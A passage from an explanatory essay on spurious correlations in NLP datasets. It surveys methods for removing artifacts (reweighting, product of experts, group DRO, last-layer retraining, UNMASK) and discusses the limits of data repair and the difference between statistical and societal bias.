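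Language models can now do the editing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, GPT-5 mini rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis, so that a hypothesis beginning "Nobody is" appears once with its old label and once with a new one. Further fine-tuning on these pairs alone lowered a small model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI items from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of original items, freshly drawn for each pass through the data, kept accuracy at 88.4%. With either recipe, the share of test pairs on which the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The experiment did not measure fairness, and some of this gain may come from the model learning GPT-5 mini's way of rewriting, since the same procedure produced the training and test pairs.

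Swapping gender words in training examples applies the same idea to bias. Li (2022), in *Debiasing NLP models and datasets with influence functions*, studied a BERT model that recognises jokes. For humorous test texts, the ten most influential training examples had an average offence score of 1.39, compared with 0.45 for other texts, which suggests that the model had partly learned to associate sexist content with humour. Li then took 100 influential and offensive training examples and swapped "she" for "he", "mother" for "father" and so on. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas deleting those examples lowered it by about two points. Li did not measure whether the swap made the model less biased.

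Reweighting keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a simple version. They first train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that sees just the suspect feature, and then set

weight(i) = 1 − b(i),

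where b(i) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of example i. Take the word "nobody" in SNLI, with its 2,368 contradictions and 13 exceptions. A model that knows only whether the word is present would put the probability of contradiction at 0.99454. Each contradiction then gets a weight of 0.00546 and, if the other two labels count as one, each of the 13 exceptions gets 0.99454. Both sets now have a total weight of 12.9, so the word no longer favours either answer. The method depends on having some exceptions to give weight to.

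*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) uses weights to stop identity words from predicting toxicity. The weight of a comment is P(y) / P(y|z), where y is its label and z is its length and the identity words it contains. Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic but 50% of those with a certain identity word are. Toxic comments with the word get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and harmless ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the weighted share of toxic comments with the word down to 10%. This correction is right only if comments that mention the group are no more likely than others to be toxic in the target distribution D*. If people really direct more abuse at that group, the weights remove a true correlation along with the false one.

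*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026) also uses reweighting, despite its title, giving less weight to SNLI items on which a hypothesis-only model is confident. Agreement between the main model and the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%. The result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure cannot be right for the same test items, since two models that are correct 89.1% and 57.7% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of items, more than the reported 45.00%. If the lower figure is right, even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of items.

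### Changing the objective

In the method called product of experts, the bias-only model takes part in the training. For each example, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for every label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_combined(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_bias(label)

Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction correct. The developer then uses the main model without the bias-only model.

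Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 and each other label 0.005, and the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias-only one. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.01, and learning the shortcut would barely reduce it. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is −ln 0.005 = 5.3, and the main model can reduce it only by using other evidence in the sentences. Clark and colleagues used methods of this kind to raise a model's score by 9 points on a reading-comprehension test that adds distracting sentences to the passage.

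The mathematical justification assumes that, among examples with the same label, the suspect feature is unrelated to the rest of the input. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added two markers to inference items. The first usually revealed the label, and the second showed when the first was unreliable. On the unreliable items, an unbiased model would give the label suggested by the first marker a probability of 33%. The corrected model gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to treat the marker as evidence against that label. When the model also learned how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, the figure rose to 34.5%. A toxicity classifier with the same problem would treat the mention of a group as a sign that a comment is harmless.

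Clark and colleagues have to know the bias to build the bias-only model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by replacing that model with a weak one trained in the ordinary way, which is expected to learn whatever shortcuts the data contains.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the quantity that training minimises. In place of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

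minimise over θ: max over g of [average loss of the model θ on group g]

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the item contains a negation. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training items.

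At first, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on new items only slightly, from 65.7% with ordinary training to 66.4%. BERT is large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the exceptions, and once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the method has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early, before the model had memorised the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% without it, while average accuracy was 81.4% with it and 82.8% without it. The method requires someone to choose the groups in advance and label every training example with its group.

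### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract into a score for each label. Deep feature reweighting, introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, starts with ordinary training on all the data. It then replaces the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. Retraining the last layer takes minutes because the earlier layers stay unchanged.

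Retraining only the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have learned the right features as well as the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a model on images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On new images that mixed the two, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%, about the same as for a model trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The model had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

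This may be the strongest argument for repair, because it suggests that even a badly biased model has often already learned what it needs to be fairer. But *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that a network sometimes discards useful information before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy.

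Kirichenko and colleagues compared their CivilComments results with published figures for other methods. One of these methods, Just Train Twice, trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the model got wrong.

| Method | Where it uses identity labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 69.3% | 91.1% |
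| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | New last layer and tuning | 70.1% | 87.2% |

All three corrections raise worst-group accuracy by about 14 points, which is strong evidence that the improvement is real and does not depend on one technique. The corrected models still misclassify about 30% of the worst group. The corrections differ much more in how many errors they add than in how much they help the worst group. Compared with ordinary training, deep feature reweighting makes about five more errors per hundred comments, and Just Train Twice makes about one more.

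Each correction in the table needs at least some comments with identity labels, which are expensive and can exist only for groups that somebody thought of. Other researchers try to avoid using these labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) sorts training examples into likely majority and minority groups by how they cluster, then retrains on a balanced sample. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) slightly distorts each training image and treats those whose predicted label changes as probable exceptions to the shortcut. Rebalancing the data on this basis raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Such methods show which examples are difficult for a model but do not identify the artifact.

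### UNMASK: from finding an artifact to removing it

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine detection and correction in one automated procedure, which describes each artifact in a form that people can read. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any input, for example according to whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code fits the description. On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, of which 223 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate ones.
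2. A significance test picks out patterns that occur unusually often with one label. A pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on a part held back for the purpose. The ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision go forward.
3. GPT-4o edits each pattern out of a sample of inputs while trying to keep the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the classifier is using the pattern.
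4. The same lines of code sort the training data into groups by pattern and label. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers from each group completes the correction.

The third step's reliability depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, which is good enough to measure an average effect.

On CivilComments, both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten patterns. Six of the patterns contain words for identities, and together they cover all eight identities in the dataset except "male" and "female", although nobody had specified which identities the system should look for. The other four are mentions of social issues such as racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Editing out religious words lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 43 points, and editing out words for sexual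 orientation lowered it by 49. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern because the edits also removed other detected patterns.

Retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and RoBERTa's from 55.66% to 72.12%, averaged over three runs. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.59% to 90.99%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-added identity labels, so the automatic groups appear to be at least as good on this dataset. For BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava left out the interjections, which had no significant effect on their own. With all ten patterns, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 70.67%.

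They also tried simpler ways of choosing the patterns. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, and none referred to an identity. Yet groups based on these words raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.80%. This gain was almost half of UNMASK's, though the result varied widely between runs. Breaking the link between identity and toxicity therefore probably does not fully explain the improvement. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, but the balanced groups contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so retraining on them probably makes a classifier more likely to call any comment toxic.

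The uncorrected BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about four in ten of them. A classifier can improve on that group just by flagging more comments. The correction improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy, so the corrected model must do worse on some other comments, most likely harmless ones that it now flags. The experiment is good evidence that the correction makes accuracy more even across groups, but it doesn't show that people who write harmless comments about their own identity are wrongly flagged less often.

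### False alarms against missed abuse

Ravuru and Srivastava give results for all 16 groups only for product of experts, where they compare UNMASK's patterns with those from three simpler methods. With UNMASK's patterns, BERT raised fewer false alarms on comments that mention an identity. It was more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments, by 0.12 to 6.10 points, and the gain was largest for comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. But it missed more of the abuse, and was less accurate on all eight groups of toxic comments, by 0.90 to 5.86 points. They think this happened because UNMASK's patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly.

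The unweighted average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.64% with this correction and 77.67% for the uncorrected BERT. The spread between groups shrank by a third, so the correction distributed errors more evenly without making the model more accurate on average. Whether that is fairer depends on how bad it is to silence a harmless comment about being gay compared with leaving up an attack on gay people. Worst-group accuracy doesn't weigh these two errors against each other, and it can rank models wrongly for someone who cares mainly about false alarms. It was 65.96% with UNMASK's patterns and 69.34% with the list of insults, although UNMASK's version flagged fewer harmless comments in every group than the simpler methods did on average.

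### No single correction works everywhere

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on MultiNLI. The ten patterns included word overlap and negation, the artifacts that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern most strongly tied to its label was a premise with a word such as "always" and a hypothesis with a word such as "never". The test did not show that either model used it, and they take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But they had only 27 edited examples of this pattern, and the average drop of 7.4 points was sizable, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

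Retraining the last layer, the best correction for toxicity, failed on inference. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93%. A version of product of experts with added weights for each group did best. On HANS, which tests for the overlap shortcut, it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99% and RoBERTa's from 74.48% to 78.56%. BERT's 64.99% is still modest, since a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. On CivilComments, however, the same method gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of only 64.66%, compared with 71.84% from retraining the last layer. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that shortcuts in inference are spread over three labels in ways that a new last layer cannot separate, while identity words mostly push a comment towards one label.

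Better pretraining may not make corrections unnecessary. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but stronger pretraining. It scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS before any correction, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 3 points lower. One comparison between two older models cannot establish a trend, but it shows that a model can get better at resisting one kind of artifact without getting better at resisting the kind that harms people.

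The system found no artifacts in the sentiment data, which Ravuru and Srivastava count as a success because the patterns that passed its statistical filter were words such as "terrible" and "superb", which are legitimate evidence of whether a review is positive. They had enough data to test 13 of these patterns across two datasets, and editing them out shifted BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. When they applied the correction anyway, BERT's accuracy hardly changed on film reviews but fell from 78.95% to 75.28% on tweets. This was a single run with one model.

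One of the two datasets was IMDB, where Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown that BERT can rely on ratings such as "8/10". None of UNMASK's ten patterns for IMDB involves such ratings, perhaps because few reviews contain them. The UNMASK paper acknowledges that the method cannot detect anything that a line of code cannot express, including differences in topic and style. Dialect would be hard to express in a line of code, so UNMASK might well have missed the artifact that led classifiers to flag tweets in African American English.

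The insults on the CivilComments list raise the opposite problem. "Idiot" is often what makes a comment toxic. So although the edits show that both classifiers depend on the word, it is probably not an artifact, just like "amazing" in a film review.

### Surface patterns in preference data

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, which learns to score responses from examples of preferred and rejected ones. An artifact in these examples could affect everything the chat model writes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two steps of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for testing reward models, and found surface patterns in five of its six parts.

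In the Focus part, the odds that a response was a rejected one were 6.4 times as high if it had more than 300 words, and 6.1 times as high if it had more than three bullet points. In the mathematics part, the odds that a response was the preferred one were 22.7 times as high if it contained the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step". In the part on factual accuracy, those odds were 2.8 times as high if the response had section headings. The largest figure, 161, was for responses in the safety part that refused a request involving personal information. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

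Some of these correlations may be legitimate. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, so a careful annotator would prefer it too. The phrase in the mathematics part is a better candidate for an artifact, because announcing a step-by-step solution does not make it correct. None of the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava list concerns a group of people. They also did not test any reward models, so it is unknown whether any reward model relies on these patterns or whether reward model training data contains them.

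## The view that repairing data is not enough

Anyone who corrects a dataset needs a target, usually a list of words or patterns. But language contains far more correlations than anyone can list, and they overlap, because a sentence that contains one suspect word contains other words too. Some researchers conclude that removing some correlations will leave others in place or even create new ones, so developers must also change how models learn. Serrano and colleagues weakened thousands of correlations at once, found that models still relied on them, and concluded that reducing bias is not purely a "data problem". (By bias they mean any correlation between a feature and a label, whether or not it concerns people.)

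### Balanced words, predictive pairs

Four short film reviews are enough to show the difficulty:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| It was a long French film. | positive |
| It was a long German film. | negative |
| It was a short French film. | negative |
| It was a short German film. | positive |

"Long", "short", "French" and "German" each appear in one positive and one negative review, and the other words appear in all four. No single word predicts the label, so balancing single words would change nothing. But "long French" appears only in a positive review, and a model that memorises the four pairs will get every label right, although nothing about long French films makes people like them. If the words were "Black", "White", "men" and "women" and the labels were "toxic" and "harmless", a dataset could associate "Black women" with toxicity even though each word appeared equally often under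 both labels.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model that memorised these phrases would judge "not very good" to be positive because it contains "very good".

The next step is to balance pairs of words as well, by adding examples in which each pair has the opposite label. This would remove the artifact from the film reviews, but it would also remove the evidence in the four phrases that "not good" is negative, leaving a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument to whole datasets. They argue that if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common with each label, the data contains no information about the labels. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing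 would remove every artifact and keep the meaning. The two toy datasets suggest that no such amount exists in general, because their counts are identical and only someone who knows what the words mean can tell which pairs a model should use.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need some of these correlations. A model asked who the US president is should name the current one unless the context points to another year. They make an exception for stereotypes about groups of people, where developers have good reason to avoid a default answer, but the limits of balancing apply there too. They acknowledge that balancing removes some artifacts and can help models generalise. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the hope of a perfectly clean dataset than against partial repairs.

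### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues tested how well balancing works in practice. They chose tasks in which no single word should reveal the answer, mainly natural language inference and deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (the QQP dataset). This choice largely avoids Eisenstein's objection that some words, such as "amazing" in a film review, are legitimate evidence.

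They gave every training example a weight and searched for weights that came as close as possible to satisfying this equation for every word and every label:

(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

Word imbalance is the average gap between the two sides. The analysis includes 3,866 words for SNLI and 4,386 for QQP, nearly every word that occurs in at least 100 examples.

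To see whether a model still relied on suspect words, Serrano and colleagues again compared its accuracy on test items with a word's usual label and on items with an unusual one. Suppose that 12 test items contain a suspect word, eight with the usual label and four without, and that the model gets nine right, including all eight with the usual label. Nine correct answers can be spread over 12 items in 220 ways, and only four of those include all eight. If the model were equally good at both kinds of item, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 4/220, or 0.018. This probability is the p-value, which they calculated for all the suspect words together.

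They fine-tuned RoBERTa three times on each version of the data:

| Dataset | Word imbalance, before and after | Word-pair imbalance, before and after | p-values before | p-values after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

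After reweighting, the evidence of bias was weaker but still overwhelming on SNLI and QQP, and it disappeared on QNLI. Reweighting failed on MultiNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with, and the figure rose from 0.022 to 0.084.

Pretraining could have caused the remaining bias, so Serrano and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on the reweighted data. These networks were biased on all three datasets, with p-values of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Something in the reweighted data must still have favoured the usual labels.

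Word pairs are one candidate. Serrano and colleagues sampled 200 pairs from each dataset and found that balancing the words had made the pairs less balanced, as the table shows. Suppose, for example, that four contradictions and two entailments contain "sleeping", and that one of each contains "sleeping dog". Halving the weight of the contradictions balances "sleeping", with a total weight of 2 for each label. But "sleeping dog" now has a weight of 0.5 for contradiction and 1 for entailment.

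A lack of variety may also matter. Giving more weight to SNLI's 13 exceptions for "nobody" still leaves the model with only 13 sentences to learn from. Some exceptions may also be poor examples. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what anyone's favourite thing is, so a hypothesis containing "favorite" should nearly always be neutral. One with a different label may be a mistake.

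This last possibility weakens the test. If items with unusual labels are harder or noisier, a model will do worse on them even if it ignores the suspect word. The p-values also measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size, so they do not show how much of the reliance the reweighting removed.

A defender of data repair could add that the repair was incomplete. Word imbalance fell by only 30% in SNLI. It fell by 69% in QQP, but the remaining imbalance (0.047) was still higher than QNLI's before repair. The only dataset that ended up with very little imbalance was also the only one on which the fine-tuned models showed no clear bias. Word pairs also cannot explain much of what remained in QQP, where their imbalance hardly changed.

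The experiment therefore shows how hard a thorough repair is, even for a program that can adjust hundreds of thousands of weights and only has to balance single words, but it does not establish that models would stay biased after such a repair.

### Edited examples that strengthen other shortcuts

Adding counterfactual examples, edited so that a different label is correct, gives the model new sentences, which reweighting does not. But these sentences can contain artifacts too, because editors have habits. Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that edited SNLI items had stronger artifacts than the originals. An even larger share of items with a negation in the hypothesis were contradictions, and an even larger share of items with high word overlap were entailments.

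They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on either edited data or the same amount of ordinary data, and tested it on items that contain a negation but are not contradictions. On one test set, accuracy was 49.6% with the edited data and 57.5% with the ordinary data. On another, it was 55.7% and 63.3%. People had made the edits to weaken shortcuts, but the edited data made the model rely more on negation. The test for word overlap was uninformative because both models scored below 10% on the hard cases.

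Workers who change only a few features also leave the model unprepared for the others. Joshi and He measured this effect by sorting the edits into types. A model trained on items in which workers had only inserted words was right on 55.0% of the test items with a changed negation, while a model trained on ordinary data was right on 69.3%.

Huang, Liu and Bowman similarly found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that edited examples helped models handle new kinds of text, but that a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The edited examples also sometimes made models less robust on difficult test items.

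These results are a serious problem for counterfactual data as crowd workers usually produce it, but less of a problem for the idea of using counterfactual data. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. Giving workers better instructions, or telling a language model to vary its edits, might avoid much of the damage.

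### The same association in two datasets

A language model's pretraining and fine-tuning data may both contain the same stereotype, so developers who want to remove it need to know which stage it comes from.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied this with RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was predicting a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. They compared how often the classifier was right for people whose biographies had used "she" and for those whose biographies had used "he". The second was detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where they measured false alarms on comments that mention any of 50 identity terms.

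Changing the pretrained model made little difference. Removing the directions associated with gender from RoBERTa's representations of words weakened its tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". After fine-tuning, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography had used "he". Even a network with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

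The fine-tuning data predicted the disparities much better than the pretrained model's gender associations did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A change in those associations as large as the one the technique achieved for nurses corresponded to a difference of only 0.5%.

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough to repair by editing, but when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the disparities barely changed. For toxicity, they removed all comments that mention an identity term. False alarms became somewhat less frequent, but mostly the same terms still caused the most (the correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). The classifier labeled the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned this from web text in which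 people use the word as an insult. When they removed the same comments and also skipped pretraining, the pattern disappeared, but it came back if they left in even a few of the comments.

So fine-tuning data alone can produce the disparities, even in a model with no pretraining, and pretraining alone can preserve them when the fine-tuning data no longer mentions the group. This is the best evidence in the debate that repairing one dataset may not be enough, because it concerns real disparities between groups, while the SNLI results concern words like "nobody".

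Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated most of these tests with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* and got much the same results, although the title sounds like a rebuttal. They too found that the fine-tuning data mattered far more than the pretrained model, and that balancing pronouns did not help. Their new finding concerns words that stand in for gender, as "mother" does. When they deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents most similarly to "he" or "she", the disparity in the pretrained model shrank for every occupation.

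Data repair can therefore work if it removes the features that reveal the group instead of only balancing the numbers. This is easier for gender in biographies, where a short list of words carries much of the information. Deleting 75 words would not hide African American English, which differs from other dialects in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues are more optimistic about fixing the model before others adapt it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), they fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again on a new task without any correction, and report that some of the benefit carried over. This does not necessarily conflict with the other results. Steed and colleagues altered the pretrained model's word representations directly, while Jin and colleagues trained the model further, which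 may change it more deeply.

### When every label is correct

The data repairs described so far try to fix an imbalance between words and labels. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) studies a shortcut unrelated to the wording of the task. Training examples sometimes come with extra information, such as a quality rating or another model's score, and a model can learn to read the answer from it if developers leave it in the text.

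Jia and Wu fine-tuned three open-weight models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Every label was correct. The right option always had "(Reward: 5)" next to it, and the wrong ones had "(Reward: 0)". At test time, they moved the 5 to a wrong option. The models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned without scores. Training with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" had the same effect, so the word's meaning was not the reason.

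When the researchers removed the scores, the models answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, at most about 8 percentage points below the models that had never seen scores, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing alarming. Two of the models still followed the scores on 97% and 100% of the questions after being told to ignore them.

The problem is sometimes visible. Jia and Wu converted GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to multiple choice. Accuracy without the scores fell to between 32% and 41%, compared with 81% to 87% when the score had pointed to the right answer only about half the time during training. Jia and Wu could not explain why the two datasets differed.

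Part of the effect Jia and Wu observed may also have existed before fine-tuning. A model trained only on general instructions, without any scores, followed the misplaced score on 59.7% of the questions, and ordinary training on CommonsenseQA may suppress this tendency. Jia and Wu did not examine how common such fields are in real training data, and none of their experiments involved a group of people. But a field that recorded an author's region or first language could cause unfair errors in the same way if it predicted the label.

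People who favour repairing data can reasonably reply that the score is an artifact, because it would not mark the right answer on the questions people actually ask. Jia and Wu's results suggest that weakening the correlation between the score and the right answer can reduce a model's dependence on it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a Qwen3 model followed the misplaced score 94.6% of the time if the score had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. Jia and Wu recommend listing the fields a model can see, checking how well each predicts the answer, and then moving or removing each one while the question stays the same. UNMASK similarly tests patterns in the text itself by editing a pattern out and checking whether the prediction changes.

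This reply works well for a separate field, which a developer can find by looking at the data's format and delete without changing the question. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting it solves the problem in full-scale training. Even a small number of scores matters. In one run, about 61 of Gemma's 6,000 training examples had scores. Its accuracy on questions with a misplaced score was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a separate model trained without scores. The reply does little about a dialect or an unusual combination of words, which nobody can delete without rewriting the text.

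### Changing how models learn

If some artifacts will always remain in the data, it makes sense to train models to resist them. Product of experts and reweighting by a bias-only model are meant to do this by reducing how much a known shortcut lowers the training loss. However, they can fail in the same way as repairs to the data.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with two planted shortcuts each and gave the correction method information about only one of them. In one dataset, the model had to recognise synonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness". In some items, replacing "hate" with "like" or "love" revealed the label. In others, the label depended on whether both sentences had the same opening phrase, such as "What we think". They then measured how often BERT's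 predictions agreed with each shortcut, where 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance.

| Training method | Agreement with the targeted shortcut | Agreement with the hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.902 | 0.750 | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.486 | 0.999 | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 0.495 | 1.000 | 70.1% |

Both corrections eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut but made the model depend completely on the hidden one. They increased reliance on the hidden shortcut on all six datasets, though sometimes only slightly. Anyone who tested only for the targeted shortcut would have thought the correction had succeeded. The planted shortcuts were unusually clean, so the effect may be weaker in real data. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that changing the training objective avoids the problems of changing the data. In either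 case, someone chooses which shortcut to target, and the model can switch to whatever else predicts the label.

Other changes do not need to target a specific artifact. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that models gradually stop relying on word overlap when trained for longer. Larger models rely on it less, and the difference seems to come from pretraining. These findings support the claim that the learner matters as well as the data, but they concern only one artifact in tasks that compare two texts. Such models are also not necessarily fairer, as Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa showed.

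Schwartz and Stanovsky propose letting a model decline to answer. Forcing a classifier to always choose a label encourages it to rely on any weak cue when the text is ambiguous. They tested a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews with the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The sentence does not reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, influenced most by words such as "great" and "surprise". A moderation system could pass such cases to a person, but selecting only those with low confidence would have missed this one. The model would have to learn from ambiguous examples when to abstain.

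If artifacts cannot all be removed, researchers also need to know how well a model performs despite the ones that remain. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that filtering biased examples out of the training data can hide this. They recommend strengthening the artifacts in the training data instead, so that a model has to overcome them to do well.

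## The view that much unfairness is not an artifact

A model can treat people unfairly because of accurate correlations. Women make up about 86.8% of registered nurses in the United States, according to official figures in *Picturing Perceptions* (2026). A perfect random sample of American nurses would show the same imbalance, and a model trained on it would learn to associate nursing with women. This correlation is not an artifact, because it holds in the target distribution D* as well as in the training data, so a search for artifacts should leave it alone.

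Some critics conclude that much of the unfairness in language models does not come from faulty data. Anyone who calls the link between women and nursing an error has to make a moral choice about what D* should look like instead.

### Accurate predictions that treat people unfairly

Suppose a recruiter's software guesses occupations from biographies, and one biography fits a nurse and a surgeon equally well apart from its pronoun. The training data has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, but women are 87% of the nurses and 30% of the surgeons. If the biography uses "she", the probability that it describes a nurse is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.30) = 74%. If it uses "he", the probability is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.70) = 16%. Both figures are correct for this population, and a model that ignored the pronoun would make more mistakes. Yet a recruiter who used the model to find surgeons would pass over women whose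 biographies differed only in the pronoun from those of men it selected. Steed and colleagues similarly found that their classifier recognised male surgeons more often than female ones.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish two problems that people often call "biased data". Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias is an objectionable feature of the world that the data records correctly. Arrest records can have both. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same offence, the records misstate who commits crimes. Mitchell and colleagues ask whether perfectly measured crime data would be free of bias, and answer, "In a statistical sense, yes. In a normative sense, no", because crime rates also reflect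 how a society defines crime.

Removing artifacts addresses statistical bias but cannot address societal bias, and it may help a model reproduce an injustice more faithfully. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that algorithms in general can reinforce inequalities by reproducing them accurately.

### Choosing the target distribution

The target share of women among nurses could be the current 86.8%, an equal 50%, or the share that would exist if nobody had faced discrimination or pressure in choosing a career, which nobody can observe. Each target requires a different correction. To reach an equal split by reweighting, a developer would give each woman's biography a weight of 0.5/0.868 = 0.58 and each man's a weight of 0.5/0.132 = 3.79. If the developer believed that women would make up 70% of nurses in a just society, the weights would be 0.81 and 2.27. Data about actual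 nurses cannot show which weights are right. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) says that describing what the world ought to look like requires a philosophical concept.

The choice also determines who or what counts as biased. *Picturing Perceptions* describes a tool that compares people's beliefs about professions with labour statistics. Someone who thinks half of all nurses are men would get a score showing they underestimate the imbalance. The same belief would show no bias if it were compared with an equal split.

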